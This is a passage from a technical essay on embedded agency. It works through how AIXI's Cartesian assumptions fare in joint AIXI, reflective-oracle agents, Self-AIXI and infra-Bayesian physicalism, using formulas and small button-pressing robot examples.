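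To fix this, he requires that the agent be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. He then lets the agent search for proofs about its successor with unlimited computing time, and finds that the problem is still unsolved. In this case, theorists could keep the unlimited computing power once they had ruled out the trivial solution it allowed.

### Testing the fixed boundary

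The Cartesian boundary is harder to relax in steps because it combines several assumptions. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, use Marcel Boumans's distinction between three things economists do when they assume that other things are equal: they leave out factors that have a real influence, neglect factors too small to matter, and hold other factors constant. The model of the robot leaves out the anvil, neglects the heat from the circuit board, and holds constant the program that chooses the presses.

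A theorist can relax some of these assumptions separately. Wyeth's theorem about corrupted actions allows the world to interfere with what the agent does, and his answer to Soares allows the agent to select some of its own computations. But Knuuttila and Morgan warn that omitted factors may depend on one another in complex ways, so adding them back can change the existing parts of a model. That seems likely here, because once a press can change the robot's program, the agent that plans the later presses may not be the one that makes them. The later maximisations in AIXI's formula are then no longer justified.

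The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Robert Batterman and Collin Rice on idealisations that scientists cannot remove without dismantling the model. Demski and Garrabrant's objection to arg max implies that the fixed boundary is one of these. Wyeth hopes for a small repair, which implies that the boundary could be removed while keeping the rest of the model.

For one kind of leak through the boundary, the results do change gradually. Suppose that, whatever the robot does, the chance that the world interferes with its computation is at most $\delta$ in each cycle. Over *m* cycles, the chance of any interference is at most $m\delta$. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, interference can change the total by at most *m*. The expected total reward of any policy $\pi$ in the actual world therefore stays close to its value in the Cartesian model:

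$$\left|V^{\pi}_{\text{actual}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{Cartesian}}\right|\le m^2\delta$$

The best policy in the Cartesian model is then at most $2m^2\delta$ worse than the best policy in the actual world. With a hundred cycles and a one-in-a-million chance of interference, the loss is at most 0.02 out of a possible 100. The boundary is harmless in this case, and random hardware faults are often of this kind.

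The bound fails when the robot's actions determine the chance of interference. The third button, which gives a single reward of 2, damages the circuit board whenever the robot presses it. If the room had a million buttons and only this one were dangerous, a robot that pressed buttons at random would almost never hit it, but an agent that trusts the Cartesian model would choose it for the extra reward. Unlike a pendulum, which does not choose how far it swings, an agent can move itself into situations where the model is wrong, and an agent that maximises reward will do so whenever the model overestimates the reward there.

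A limited hypothesis class can mislead an agent in the same way, but more computing power can enlarge the class. AIXI already has unlimited computing power and may still press the third button. A different remedy, based on Wyeth's theorem, is to let AIXI learn from harmless interference first. If that works, the boundary does less damage than the example suggests.

A fixed boundary does little harm to the study of some problems. Theorists can study how a Cartesian agent falls into a trap, fails to find a password, or fails to explore because of a bad prior, without asking what the agent is made of. But in a model that holds the agent's program constant, they can't study how the agent should reason about changes to that program. On that question, the Cartesian model resembles a model of frictionless flow, which gives a definite but wrong answer about drag.

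The Cartesian side could hope for a success like Prandtl's. Perhaps only a few decisions affect the agent's own computation, so that a special theory could handle those and AIXI's theory could handle the rest. Wyeth's repairs are consistent with this division. But Prandtl could derive both parts of his theory from equations for fluids with friction, which physicists had known since the nineteenth century. There are no agreed equations for embedded agents. Many decisions may also need the special theory, since one change to an agent's program can affect every decision it makes afterwards.

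Cartesian results might still carry over without any gradual relaxation. Luo and Chua give the example of black holes. Early models assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry produced the singularities. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking settled the matter with different mathematics. They defined a singularity by paths through spacetime that end after a finite length, and proved that such paths exist under general conditions, without assuming symmetry.

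In the same way, researchers could confirm a Cartesian result by proving a counterpart in a theory that starts from the world. The original proof would not apply in that theory, but they would have learned from it what to look for. Luo and Chua also note that checks on an idealisation often arrive long after scientists needed a reason to trust it, a risk that anyone who studies Cartesian agents first has to accept.

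### Whether the two assumptions can be separated

So far, the fixed boundary and unlimited computing power have been tested as if they were independent assumptions, but in AIXI they are connected. In Yudkowsky's description of the problem that AIXI solves, the agent has unlimited computing power and the environment does not. An agent with more computing power than anything in its world can't be part of that world. If a theorist removes the boundary but keeps the environments computable, the agent must be computable too.

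Demski and Garrabrant describe embedded agents as smaller than their environments, so on their account limited computing power is part of what a theory of such agents is about. Assuming unlimited computing power would remove that part, and researchers could not postpone the problem of limited resources until after they had removed the boundary.

Reflective versions of AIXI show that theorists can separate at least part of the problem from limits on computing power. They give the agent and its environments access to the same reflective oracle, so the environments are no longer weaker than the agent. Such an agent is uncomputable, but its hypothesis class includes the agent itself.

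| Agent | Computing power | In its own hypothesis class? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Unlimited | No |
| AIXItl | Limited | No |
| Reflective AIXI | Unlimited | Yes |

AIXItl shows that limiting an agent's computing power does not put the agent among its own hypotheses, and reflective AIXI shows that an agent can be among its own hypotheses without such a limit. This supports Bensinger's distinction. It also fits Yudkowsky's method, since theorists could first look for a solution for embedded agents that assumes unlimited computing power, then deal with limited resources later.

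But an agent can belong to its own hypothesis class and still have a Cartesian boundary. It may receive percepts through a fixed channel and plan as if nothing could damage its memory. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the word "embedded", which can mean either that an agent's hypotheses include agents like itself or that the agent is a small physical part of a larger world. A theory of embeddedness in the first sense could explain why an ideal agent is well designed for a world of equally powerful agents, but not yet how the robot should reason with a circuit board too small to describe the room.

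## What happens when AIXI is extended to predict its own actions

AIXI's programs take the agent's actions as input and predict only its percepts. The most obvious way to include the agent in its own model of the world is to remove that input and have each program predict actions as well as percepts. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) says he thinks that, without further changes, this makes "a worse theory of intelligence", although he was convinced it brilliantly solved the problem when he first worked with Hutter.

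### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter call the agent that results joint AIXI. It returns to Solomonoff's original mixture, whose programs print a sequence without any input, and applies it to the alternating sequence of actions and percepts. Let $\xi_U(x)$ be the probability that this mixture gives to a record beginning with *x*. After a history *h* and an action $a_t$, joint AIXI predicts the next percept with

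$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}\;\nu_i(e_t\mid h\,a_t)$$

where $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis about the whole record and $w_i$ is its initial weight. Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does, using these predictions.

The fraction is the hypothesis's current weight. In AIXI, this weight depends only on how well the hypothesis has predicted percepts, but here it also depends on how well it has predicted actions. Even the action under consideration changes the weights, so joint AIXI treats its own choice as evidence about the world, as evidential decision theory recommends.

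No program can generate AIXI's actions, so the prediction problem is nonrealizable for joint AIXI. This does not prove that joint AIXI predicts badly, because it only has to predict percepts, and these may follow a simple rule even when the actions do not. Researchers had usually assumed that nonrealizability would make joint AIXI fail.

### An environment that copies the last action

Wyeth and Hutter consider the simplest environment they can, in which each percept is a single bit, a reward equal to the last action. If we write a left press as 1 and a right press as 0, this is the robot's room without the camera, where the left button gives the reward. If someone else chooses the presses 1, 0, 0, 1, the record of actions and rewards is 11 00 00 11. Most people would soon notice that each reward repeats the action before it.

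AIXI easily learns to predict percepts that copy its actions, because one of its programs copies its input to its output. If that program has $\ell$ bits, AIXI's mixture gives the true percepts a total probability of at least $2^{-\ell}$, however long the record becomes. Its total surprise, in the measure used earlier for prediction, therefore never exceeds $\ell$ bits.

None of joint AIXI's programs receives the presses, so a hypothesis that contains the copying rule also has to predict the presses, and it can lose weight by predicting them badly. Suppose nine presses in ten are on the left. One hypothesis treats each press as the toss of a fair coin and copies it perfectly. Another expects a left press with probability 0.9, but after every press it leaves a 20% chance that the record will stop. Each cycle multiplies the weight of the coin hypothesis by 0.5, and that of its rival by 0.9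 × 0.8 = 0.72 after a left press or 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 after a right press. (Dividing by $\xi_U$ affects both equally.) Over ten cycles with nine left presses, the rival gains by a factor of

$$\frac{0.72^{9}\times 0.08}{0.5^{10}}\approx 4.3$$

even though it is worse at predicting percepts.

This does no lasting harm if a program can generate the pattern of presses, because a better hypothesis will predict both the presses and the copying well. But an adversary can choose presses that no program generates. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence. They show that for some infinite sequence of presses, joint AIXI infinitely often gives the correct percept a probability below a fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, a hundred such cycles reduce the combined probability of the true percepts to less than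 0.00003, and it tends to zero as the record grows.

One mixture dominates another if, for some constant *c* > 0, it always assigns at least *c* times the probability the other does. AIXI's total stays above $2^{-\ell}$ while joint AIXI's tends to zero, so joint AIXI's mixture does not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's either.

### The effect of normalising

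Solomonoff normalisation rescales the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol, which can fall short of 1 in total, so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)}{\sum_{e'}\xi_U(e'\mid h\,a_t)}$$

Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this change, the predictor learns every computable deterministic environment. The probability it assigns to the correct percept tends to 1 even if an adversary chooses the actions, provided that the percepts never stop.

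Together, the two theorems show that without normalisation, joint AIXI eventually gives the wrong percept almost no probability, but on these sequences it keeps giving a non-negligible probability to the record ending. Normalising can bring the correct percept's probability close to 1 only if the wrong percept already had a negligible share. In a late cycle, for example, the predictor might give 0.6 to the correct percept, 0.0001 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.3999 to no percept. Normalising turns the 0.6 into 0.6/0.6001, or about 0.9998.

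Normalising makes an agent's probabilities always add up to 1, so the agent is certain that another percept will follow and can no longer represent its death as missing probability, the way AIXI does on Martin and colleagues' interpretation. The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning takes, whereas AIXI's total surprise in the copy environment is at most $\ell$ bits. It is not known whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely.

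Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that avoids the problem with copying. It converts each hypothesis into a rule for predicting percepts from actions, then weights that rule only by how well it has predicted percepts. The coin hypothesis would now beat its rival, because it always predicts the percept with certainty while the rival gives it a probability of 0.8. They prove that this mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's. But a hypothesis no longer gains weight for predicting the agent's actions, so the new mixture loses much of what joint AIXI was meant to add.

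The negative theorem is also about a predictor facing an adversary, whereas joint AIXI chooses its own actions. In the copy environment, the best policy is to press left forever, which produces a record of nothing but 1s. A very short program prints that record, so if joint AIXI settled on the left button, it would soon predict the results almost perfectly. Nobody has proved that it would settle there, or that it learns to behave well in reasonable environments in general. Wyeth calls the situation "messy" and concedes that MIRI's researchers had a point. He and Hutter also think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to treat actions as separate inputs.

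### How a reflective oracle works

MIRI's researchers had expected joint AIXI to fail, and in 2015 they tried to enlarge the hypothesis class until it included AIXI. A diagonal argument seems to make this impossible. If some program could predict the output of every program, someone could write another program that uses this predictor to predict which of two buttons it will press, and then presses the other one, so the prediction would always be wrong.

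A reflective oracle answers questions about probabilities instead. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition. Each question is whether a given machine, on a given input, produces a given output with probability above some number *p*. The machine may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

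Now suppose the contrarian queries the oracle on whether it will press left with probability above 1/2. It presses right if the oracle returns yes and left if the oracle returns no. Let *r* be the probability that the oracle returns yes, so the machine presses left with probability $1-r$.

If *r* were less than 1/2, the machine would press left more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which would make *r* equal to 1. If *r* were more than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which would make *r* equal to 0. Only *r* = 1/2 is consistent. The machine then presses left exactly half the time, so the oracle can answer at random. The machine can't prove the oracle wrong, because the oracle never predicts a single press.

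The oracle's answers determine what the machines do, which in turn determines which answers are correct. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to show that at least one set of answers is consistent with the behaviour it produces. If a machine may run forever without printing anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to possible outputs, which has the same effect as normalisation.

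An agent can use the oracle to estimate any of these probabilities by repeatedly halving an interval. Ten questions narrow the interval to a width of 1/1,024. The agent never has to run the machine it asks about, so two agents can predict each other without simulating each other endlessly.

### AIXI inside its own hypothesis class

With an oracle, reflective AIXI can use a hypothesis class consisting of every environment that a coin-tossing machine with the same oracle can generate. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the agent can then estimate each action's expected reward to any desired accuracy.

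It still has to choose the best action, and exact ties make this difficult. However precise its estimates are, they may never show whether two actions are equally good or differ by a tiny amount. To solve this, reflective AIXI builds a machine that prints L with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1+V(L)-V(R)\big)$$

where *V* is the expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. In the earlier calculation for two presses, the expected totals were 9/5 for left and 6/5 for right out of a possible 2, so *V* is 0.9 and 0.6. The machine prints L with probability 0.65, the oracle answers yes, and the agent presses left. In an exact tie the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but then either press is equally good.

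So a machine with access to the oracle can do everything reflective AIXI does. A world that contains one or more such agents is therefore among each agent's hypotheses, which makes the learning problem realizable.

This construction also solved an old problem in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Their theorem requires each player's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to what the other players actually do. This is easy to arrange for small sets of strategies but hard for large ones, because the set has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a solution by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein that uses reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues point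 out that this earlier proof did not fully cover Kalai and Lehrer's case, and they supply one that does.

In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The theorem implies that if the players care very little about future rounds, they eventually choose each side about half the time. This is surprising because a player who maximises expected reward has a reason to randomise only when both choices are exactly equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that after small random changes to the payoffs, such ties almost never occur, and the players then fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their hypothesis class does not allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the ties exact. Foster and Young's result therefore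 still counts against applying the theorem to players without such an oracle.

Bayesian planning is not enough when the players don't know what game they are in, because they may judge exploration too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues have the players use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable game, the probability that each player's policy is close to a best response tends to 1. Leike and Hutter had found the same failure to explore in AIXI with a badly chosen prior. Putting AIXI inside its own hypothesis class doesn't fix this, which supports Wyeth's claim that some of AIXI's defects have little to do with the boundary.

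Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so reflective AIXI has an algorithm that can be stopped at any time to give its current best choice. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is better than anything proved for the original AIXI, whose exact choices may be harder to compute. But the algorithm has no useful bound on its running time, and they consider assuming unlimited computing power the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI.

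### Why all the agents need the same oracle

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and that the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, which in effect requires someone to have coordinated their designs in advance.

Suppose two robots get a reward only when they press the same button. Both pressing left and both pressing right are consistent outcomes, so one reflective oracle may give answers that fit the first while another gives answers that fit the second. If each robot consults a different one of these oracles, one presses left, the other presses right, and neither gets a reward, even though each oracle is self-consistent. Choosing a common oracle in advance solves part of the problem the robots were supposed to solve by learning about each other.

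Wyeth and colleagues concede most of this. They write that the assumption of a shared oracle is critical to their results but hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

Their better reply is that a single agent predicting itself can reasonably use one oracle for both its own actions and its surroundings. The surroundings don't have to contain an oracle, because whichever reflective oracle the agent uses, the hypothesis class includes every environment whose probabilities an ordinary program can compute to any desired accuracy. Kosoy's objection therefore applies to a room with two independently built robots, but not to the robot alone in its room.

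### Planning without control over later actions

Reflective oracles let an agent predict its own actions, but AIXI's formula has no use for those predictions, because it assumes that the agent will pick the best action in every later cycle. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which keeps one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It still maximises over the present action, but it replaces each later maximisation with an average over the actions it expects to take:

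$$\max_{a_{k+1}}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{a_{k+1}}\zeta(a_{k+1}\mid\text{history so far})$$

Here $\zeta$ is the mixture of policies. Catt and colleagues intended this to model a practical technique in which a program learns to imitate the results of its own computationally intensive planning. But it also removes the maximisations that the third button makes unjustified.

The robot could earn 10 by pressing left every time. If it assigns the damage probability *q* and expects to press left nine more times if it isn't damaged, it values the third button at $2+9(1-q)$. This is less than 10 whenever *q* is above 1/9, so a moderate suspicion of damage will keep the robot away. AIXI can't have this suspicion about its own later choices, though it may avoid the button for other reasons.

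Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but they assume that its policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, and they give no interesting example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues give an example by letting the policies consult a reflective oracle. They don't address a second assumption, that the agent is "reasonable off-policy", meaning roughly that it judges well what it would do after actions it doesn't take. Wyeth complains that this essentially assumes the conclusion.

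He illustrates the difficulty with an example from a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent who is an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island. Once in the water, it could swim across or let itself drown. Suppose the agent values reaching the other island at 1, staying put at 0.9 and drowning at 0. It will jump only if it thinks it is more than 90% likely to swim. If its initial estimate is 80%, it stays put and never finds out that it would have swum.

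AIXI would jump, because it plans the swim together with the jump. But it makes the opposite mistake when it controls a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, an example Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that can doubt its later actions may avoid those rooms, but it may also stay out of the water. Wyeth thinks some trade-off of this kind is probably unavoidable.

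### Self-reflective AIXI

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth combines joint AIXI's single mixture with a reflective oracle. The resulting agent, which he calls self-reflective AIXI, maximises only over its present action, as Self-AIXI does. Its hypotheses include its own behaviour, so its predictions converge to the true probabilities for the actions it takes.

The agent can learn from the record how its actions are interfered with. Wyeth proves that the agent's estimate of each action's value becomes accurate if the interference always gives every action at least some minimum chance of occurring. He admits that this condition guarantees exploration without the agent having to choose it. For example, if the environment occasionally pushed the reluctant swimmer into the water, the swimmer could learn that it can swim.

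Self-reflective AIXI still fails under one kind of interference. Suppose a magnet next to the circuit board always swaps left and right. The agent correctly predicts that a left press is rewarded, so it selects left. The arm presses right, the reward is 0, and this repeats in every later cycle. Wyeth's earlier agent, which recomputes what it would have chosen, learns to select right so that the arm will press left. Wyeth thinks the new agent's answer is fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants to take. But in this room the arm presses left only if the agent selects right, and self-reflective AIXI never learns this.

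A more encouraging result is that it hardly matters whether the agent starts with one joint mixture or with separate mixtures for itself and its environment. Let $\xi$ be the joint mixture, $\psi$ the mixture of environments and $\zeta$ the mixture of policies. With a reflective oracle, all of these are computable by machines that the hypothesis classes contain, so Wyeth can show that

$$\xi\ \ge\ c\,\psi\zeta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \psi\zeta\ \ge\ c'\,\xi$$

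for some positive constants *c* and *c'*. If both constants are $2^{-40}$, the total surprise of the two predictors never differs by more than 40 bits, however long the record is. Wyeth concludes that an agent that starts with separate mixtures can approximately learn that it is embedded, and an agent that starts with a joint mixture can learn that it isn't.

The same inequalities solve the problem of copying. Since $\zeta$ gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $\xi$ gives it, we can divide the actions out of the first inequality and find that $\xi$ gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $\psi$ gives them. This holds for every sequence of actions, including those an adversary would choose against joint AIXI. In this setting, the Cartesian boundary between two kinds of prediction is only a difference in the prior, which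 a limited amount of evidence can overcome.

Wyeth also claimed that, in a deterministic environment, such an agent behaves nearly as well as one that plans all its actions if it is almost certain that it will keep following its own rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions that it doesn't take. This might happen in the swimmer example, because if the rule says not to jump, jumping would be evidence that the agent had stopped following the rule, and it may then expect itself to do anything. Wyeth thinks a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might rescue the theorem, but doubts that it is true as stated.

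### Agents that resemble one another

Wyeth's work mostly concerns one agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from a team of Google researchers that includes Hutter, develops a similar idea for multiple agents. Its basic concept is a universe, which combines an agent's policy with its environment, including any other agents. An embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about which universe it is in and updates them on both its percepts and its actions. It then uses the resulting predictions to plan or improve its policy.

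The agent's expectations of others can therefore change as it learns about itself. The framework defines functional similarity between agents as the information their policies share. In the version based on the universal prior, this is the number of bits saved by describing the agents' programs together instead of separately. If a program takes 1,000 bits, two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000, while two copies of one program may take 1,010. A universe with two copies then has about $2^{990}$ times the weight of a universe with one particular unrelated pair. The agent favours universes with copies before it makes any observations, because the universal prior favours anything that compresses well.

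The effect on behaviour is clearest in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does. But if an agent thinks the other player will match its choice with probability *q*, whichever choice it makes, it expects $2q$ from cooperating and $q+3(1-q)=3-2q$ from defecting. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff when *q* is above 3/4, and *q* is 1 if the other player is an exact copy. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should count its own choice as evidence in this way.

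The framework replaces the Nash equilibrium with two new concepts. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with those of others. An *embedded equilibrium* uses the actual similarities between the agents instead. The main convergence theorem is that embedded Bayesian agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. The Google team proves that the beliefs of the universal version meet this condition, even though the hypothesis class includes every computable universe. The agents can then predict one another consistently through any number of levels of "I expect that you expect".

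The Google team also proves that the universal prior always implies some shared information between an agent's policy and its environment. But this might raise *q* so slightly above one half that the agent in the example would still defect. A subjective equilibrium requires each agent to respond well to its own beliefs, but those beliefs can be wrong about actions it never takes, as the swimmer's are.

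*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a joint mixture with a grain of truth, which Wyeth arrived at independently. Because the two reached the same construction from different starting points, it is more likely to be a natural extension of AIXI than a patch for one objection. In comments on the paper, Wyeth singles out its alternative construction, the Reflective Universal Inductor, and places it halfway between his own oracle-based predictor and logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

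### Removing the channel as well

All these agents still have a channel for percepts and a channel for actions. They can have beliefs about what comes out of the action channel, but the theory assumes that both channels exist. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) proposes several degrees of embedding, up to a model in which the agent is only bits on the universe's tape.

In such a model the third button needs no special treatment. The current changes some of the robot's bits, and the universe's program then computes what the altered bits do. A falling anvil erases the robot's bits, and heat from the circuit board and tampering with memory are also changes on the tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness.

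Wyeth and Hutter's objection that the model assumes too little is easiest to understand from the theorems about AIXI's learning, which compare an agent's predictions with a record of actions and percepts. No particular bits on the bare tape are predictions or observations, so one can't show that predictions converge or measure regret. One can still ask which initial bits would lead to the best future, but the answer could be a lookup table or a program that learns, and the model gives no reason to expect either. The model could still be true, since physics doesn't label observations either. Their objection is about what one can prove from the model, which depends on what a theorist is willing to add, and Kosoy's physicalist theory adds a good deal more.

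### Which of AIXI's results survived

| Result | Joint AIXI | With a reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprise at the percepts is limited, whatever the actions | False for some action sequences; normalising restores learning in deterministic environments, without a limit on total surprise | True for every environment in the class |
| The agent's own behaviour is among its hypotheses | No | Yes |
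| The policy is the best one given the agent's beliefs | True by definition | True if the agent plans all its later actions; unproven if it only predicts them |
| Behaviour becomes nearly optimal in an unknown environment | Unknown | True on average for Thompson sampling, but not for Bayesian planning in general |
| A program can approximate the agent's choices | Not established | Yes, for a suitable oracle |

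The theorems about prediction carried over best. They failed when Wyeth and Hutter only added actions to the sequence, but most held again once a reflective oracle put the agent inside its own hypothesis class. The oracle is a large addition to the theory, and MIRI's researchers developed it because they expected the simple repair to fail. But it also came out of work on AIXI and game theory, where the agents have fixed channels. This supports the advice to study Cartesian agents first more than it supports Wyeth's hope for a very small modification.

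AIXI's optimality guarantee has carried over only in part. Reflective AIXI keeps the guarantee because, like AIXI, it assumes that it will control its later actions. Self-reflective AIXI drops this assumption, and nobody has a valid proof that it then acts nearly as well as a planner would, even when nothing interferes with it. An embedded agent has to do without the assumption in cases like the damaged circuit board.

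None of these results helps an agent with limited computing power. Wyeth no longer believes the theory of AIXI can directly address the problem of limited computing power, because AIXI never needs a calculator or a scratchpad. He still sees some promise in studying approximations to AIXI, and he finds infra-Bayesianism increasingly promising as he looks into it.

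## How much of infra-Bayesian theory carried over to its physicalist version

Infra-Bayesianism has already gone through the kind of change that Wyeth hopes to make to AIXI. Kosoy and Appel first built it for agents with a fixed channel of actions and observations, then rebuilt it in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) for agents whose hypotheses describe the world itself. Comparing the two versions shows which parts of the theory depended on the boundary between agent and environment.

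### Beliefs as sets of distributions

An early interview with Kosoy on AXRP (2021) presents infra-Bayesianism as an answer to nonrealizability. Kosoy later explained the problem to Filan using the example of an agent that sees one bit a day. One of the agent's hypotheses is right about the even days, but none is right about the odd days. An ordinary Bayesian agent may then fail to learn about the even days too.

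To see how, suppose 80% of the even bits are 1. The odd bits follow a rule too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses, but 90% of them are 0. Hypothesis A is right about the even days and treats the odd bits as tosses of a fair coin. Hypothesis B treats the even bits as coin tosses and expects each odd bit to be 0 with probability 0.9. In a typical twenty days, the weight of B relative to A grows by a factor of

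$$\frac{0.5^{10}\times 0.9^{9}\times 0.1}{0.8^{8}\times 0.2^{2}\times 0.5^{10}}\approx 5.8$$

After two hundred days the factor is about 40 million. The agent started with the right hypothesis about the even days but has almost entirely abandoned it. Joint AIXI can abandon the copying rule in much the same way.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the even bits and leave the odd bits open. It is a set containing every probability distribution in which the even bits behave as described. The set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* traces the approach to imprecise probability, a field that already used such sets.

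### The worst-case rule

The agent judges each policy by its expected reward in the least favourable member of the set. If *H* is a set of environments and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, the agent picks

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu\in H}\ V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Suppose the right button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The robot knows only that the left button's probability is between 0.3 and 0.9 and may change from press to press. In the worst case, the left button has an expected reward of 0.3 and the right button 0.5, so the robot presses right. A robot that used the midpoint would value the left button at 0.6 and press left.

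Filan asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by averaging over the set. She answered that averaging turns the belief back into a single distribution, and Bayesian guarantees generally cover only environments that match something in the prior. The worst-case rule guarantees the robot an expected total reward of 50 over a hundred presses in every environment in the set. But this caution can reduce its reward, since a left button that always gave a reward with probability 0.9 would have earned it an expected 90.

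### Updating without changing the plan

The worst-case rule causes trouble when the agent learns something. Suppose a lamp turns red or green with equal probability, and the robot gets to press a button only if the lamp is red. There are two possible environments:

| Environment | Reward if green | Left button after red | Right button after red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

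Before the lamp comes on, a plan to press left is worth 0.5 in both environments. A plan to press right is worth 0.7 in A but only 0.2 in B, so the robot plans to press left. The lamp then turns red. If the robot now ignores what would have happened on green, the worst-case value is 0 for pressing left and 0.4 for pressing right, so it abandons its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

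Kosoy and Appel avoid this by making the robot remember what each environment would have given it under green. An updated belief contains pairs $(m,b)$, where *m* holds the original probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible and *b* is the expected reward from the outcomes that did not occur. The robot scores a plan with rewards *f* by

$$\min_{(m,b)}\Big(\sum_x m(x)f(x)+b\Big)$$

Here *b* is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. Pressing left still scores 0.5 and pressing right 0.2, so the robot keeps to its plan. Kosoy told Filan that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already studied an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form. She and Appel added a new formulation and combined the rule with reinforcement learning.

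### Infra-Bayesian regret

An infra-Bayesian agent may have no hypothesis that describes the true environment exactly, so its regret compares it with the best guarantee available for a whole set, rather than with the best policy for that environment:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,H)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{\mu\in H}V^{\pi'}_{\mu}-\min_{\mu\in H}V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

In the example with the uncertain left button, the best guarantee for a hundred presses is 50. A robot that always presses right has no regret, even in a room where the left button would have given it 90. Suppose the robot also considers the narrower hypothesis that the left button pays with probability at least 0.8 on every press. The best guarantee under that hypothesis is 80, and a robot with low regret for both hypotheses has to come close to 80 whenever the narrower one is true, though it doesn't have to find out exactly how the left button works.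 Researchers have proved regret bounds of this kind for some hypothesis classes, including in 2025.

In this version of the theory, each member of the set is still a Cartesian environment that receives actions and returns observations. But neither the definition of a convex set nor the rule of judging by the worst case involves actions or observations.

### Hypotheses about computations and physics

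A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about two things, one of which is the mathematical question of what programs output. Kosoy and Appel write $\Gamma$ for the set of "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. Three programs with one-bit outputs give eight computational universes, only one of which is mathematically correct. The theory assigns outputs even to programs that never finish, because no observation could contradict the assignment.

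The other is the physical state of the world, or its whole history. Each hypothesis has its own set $\Phi$ of possible states, so one may describe the world as particles and another as tennis balls. Neither description has to include the agent's camera.

The belief is a convex set of distributions over pairs from $\Gamma$ and $\Phi$, so it can link the two. For example, if a computer prints a program's output, the number on its screen depends on that output. Kosoy and Appel allow the probabilities in a distribution to add up to less than 1. They also replace rewards with losses, which they describe as purely a change of notation, so the worst case is now the highest expected loss.

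### Which computations the world runs

To find the agent in such a world, Kosoy and Appel invented the bridge transform, which uses a joint belief about computations and physics to determine which computations the world runs. The basic idea is that the world runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

The transform adds a third item to each pair, a set $\alpha$ of computational universes that the physical world does not distinguish between. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. If the product is 63 in every member of $\alpha$, the world contains that calculation. If it is 16 in one member and 42 in another, nothing in the world depends on the product, so nobody has worked it out on a calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

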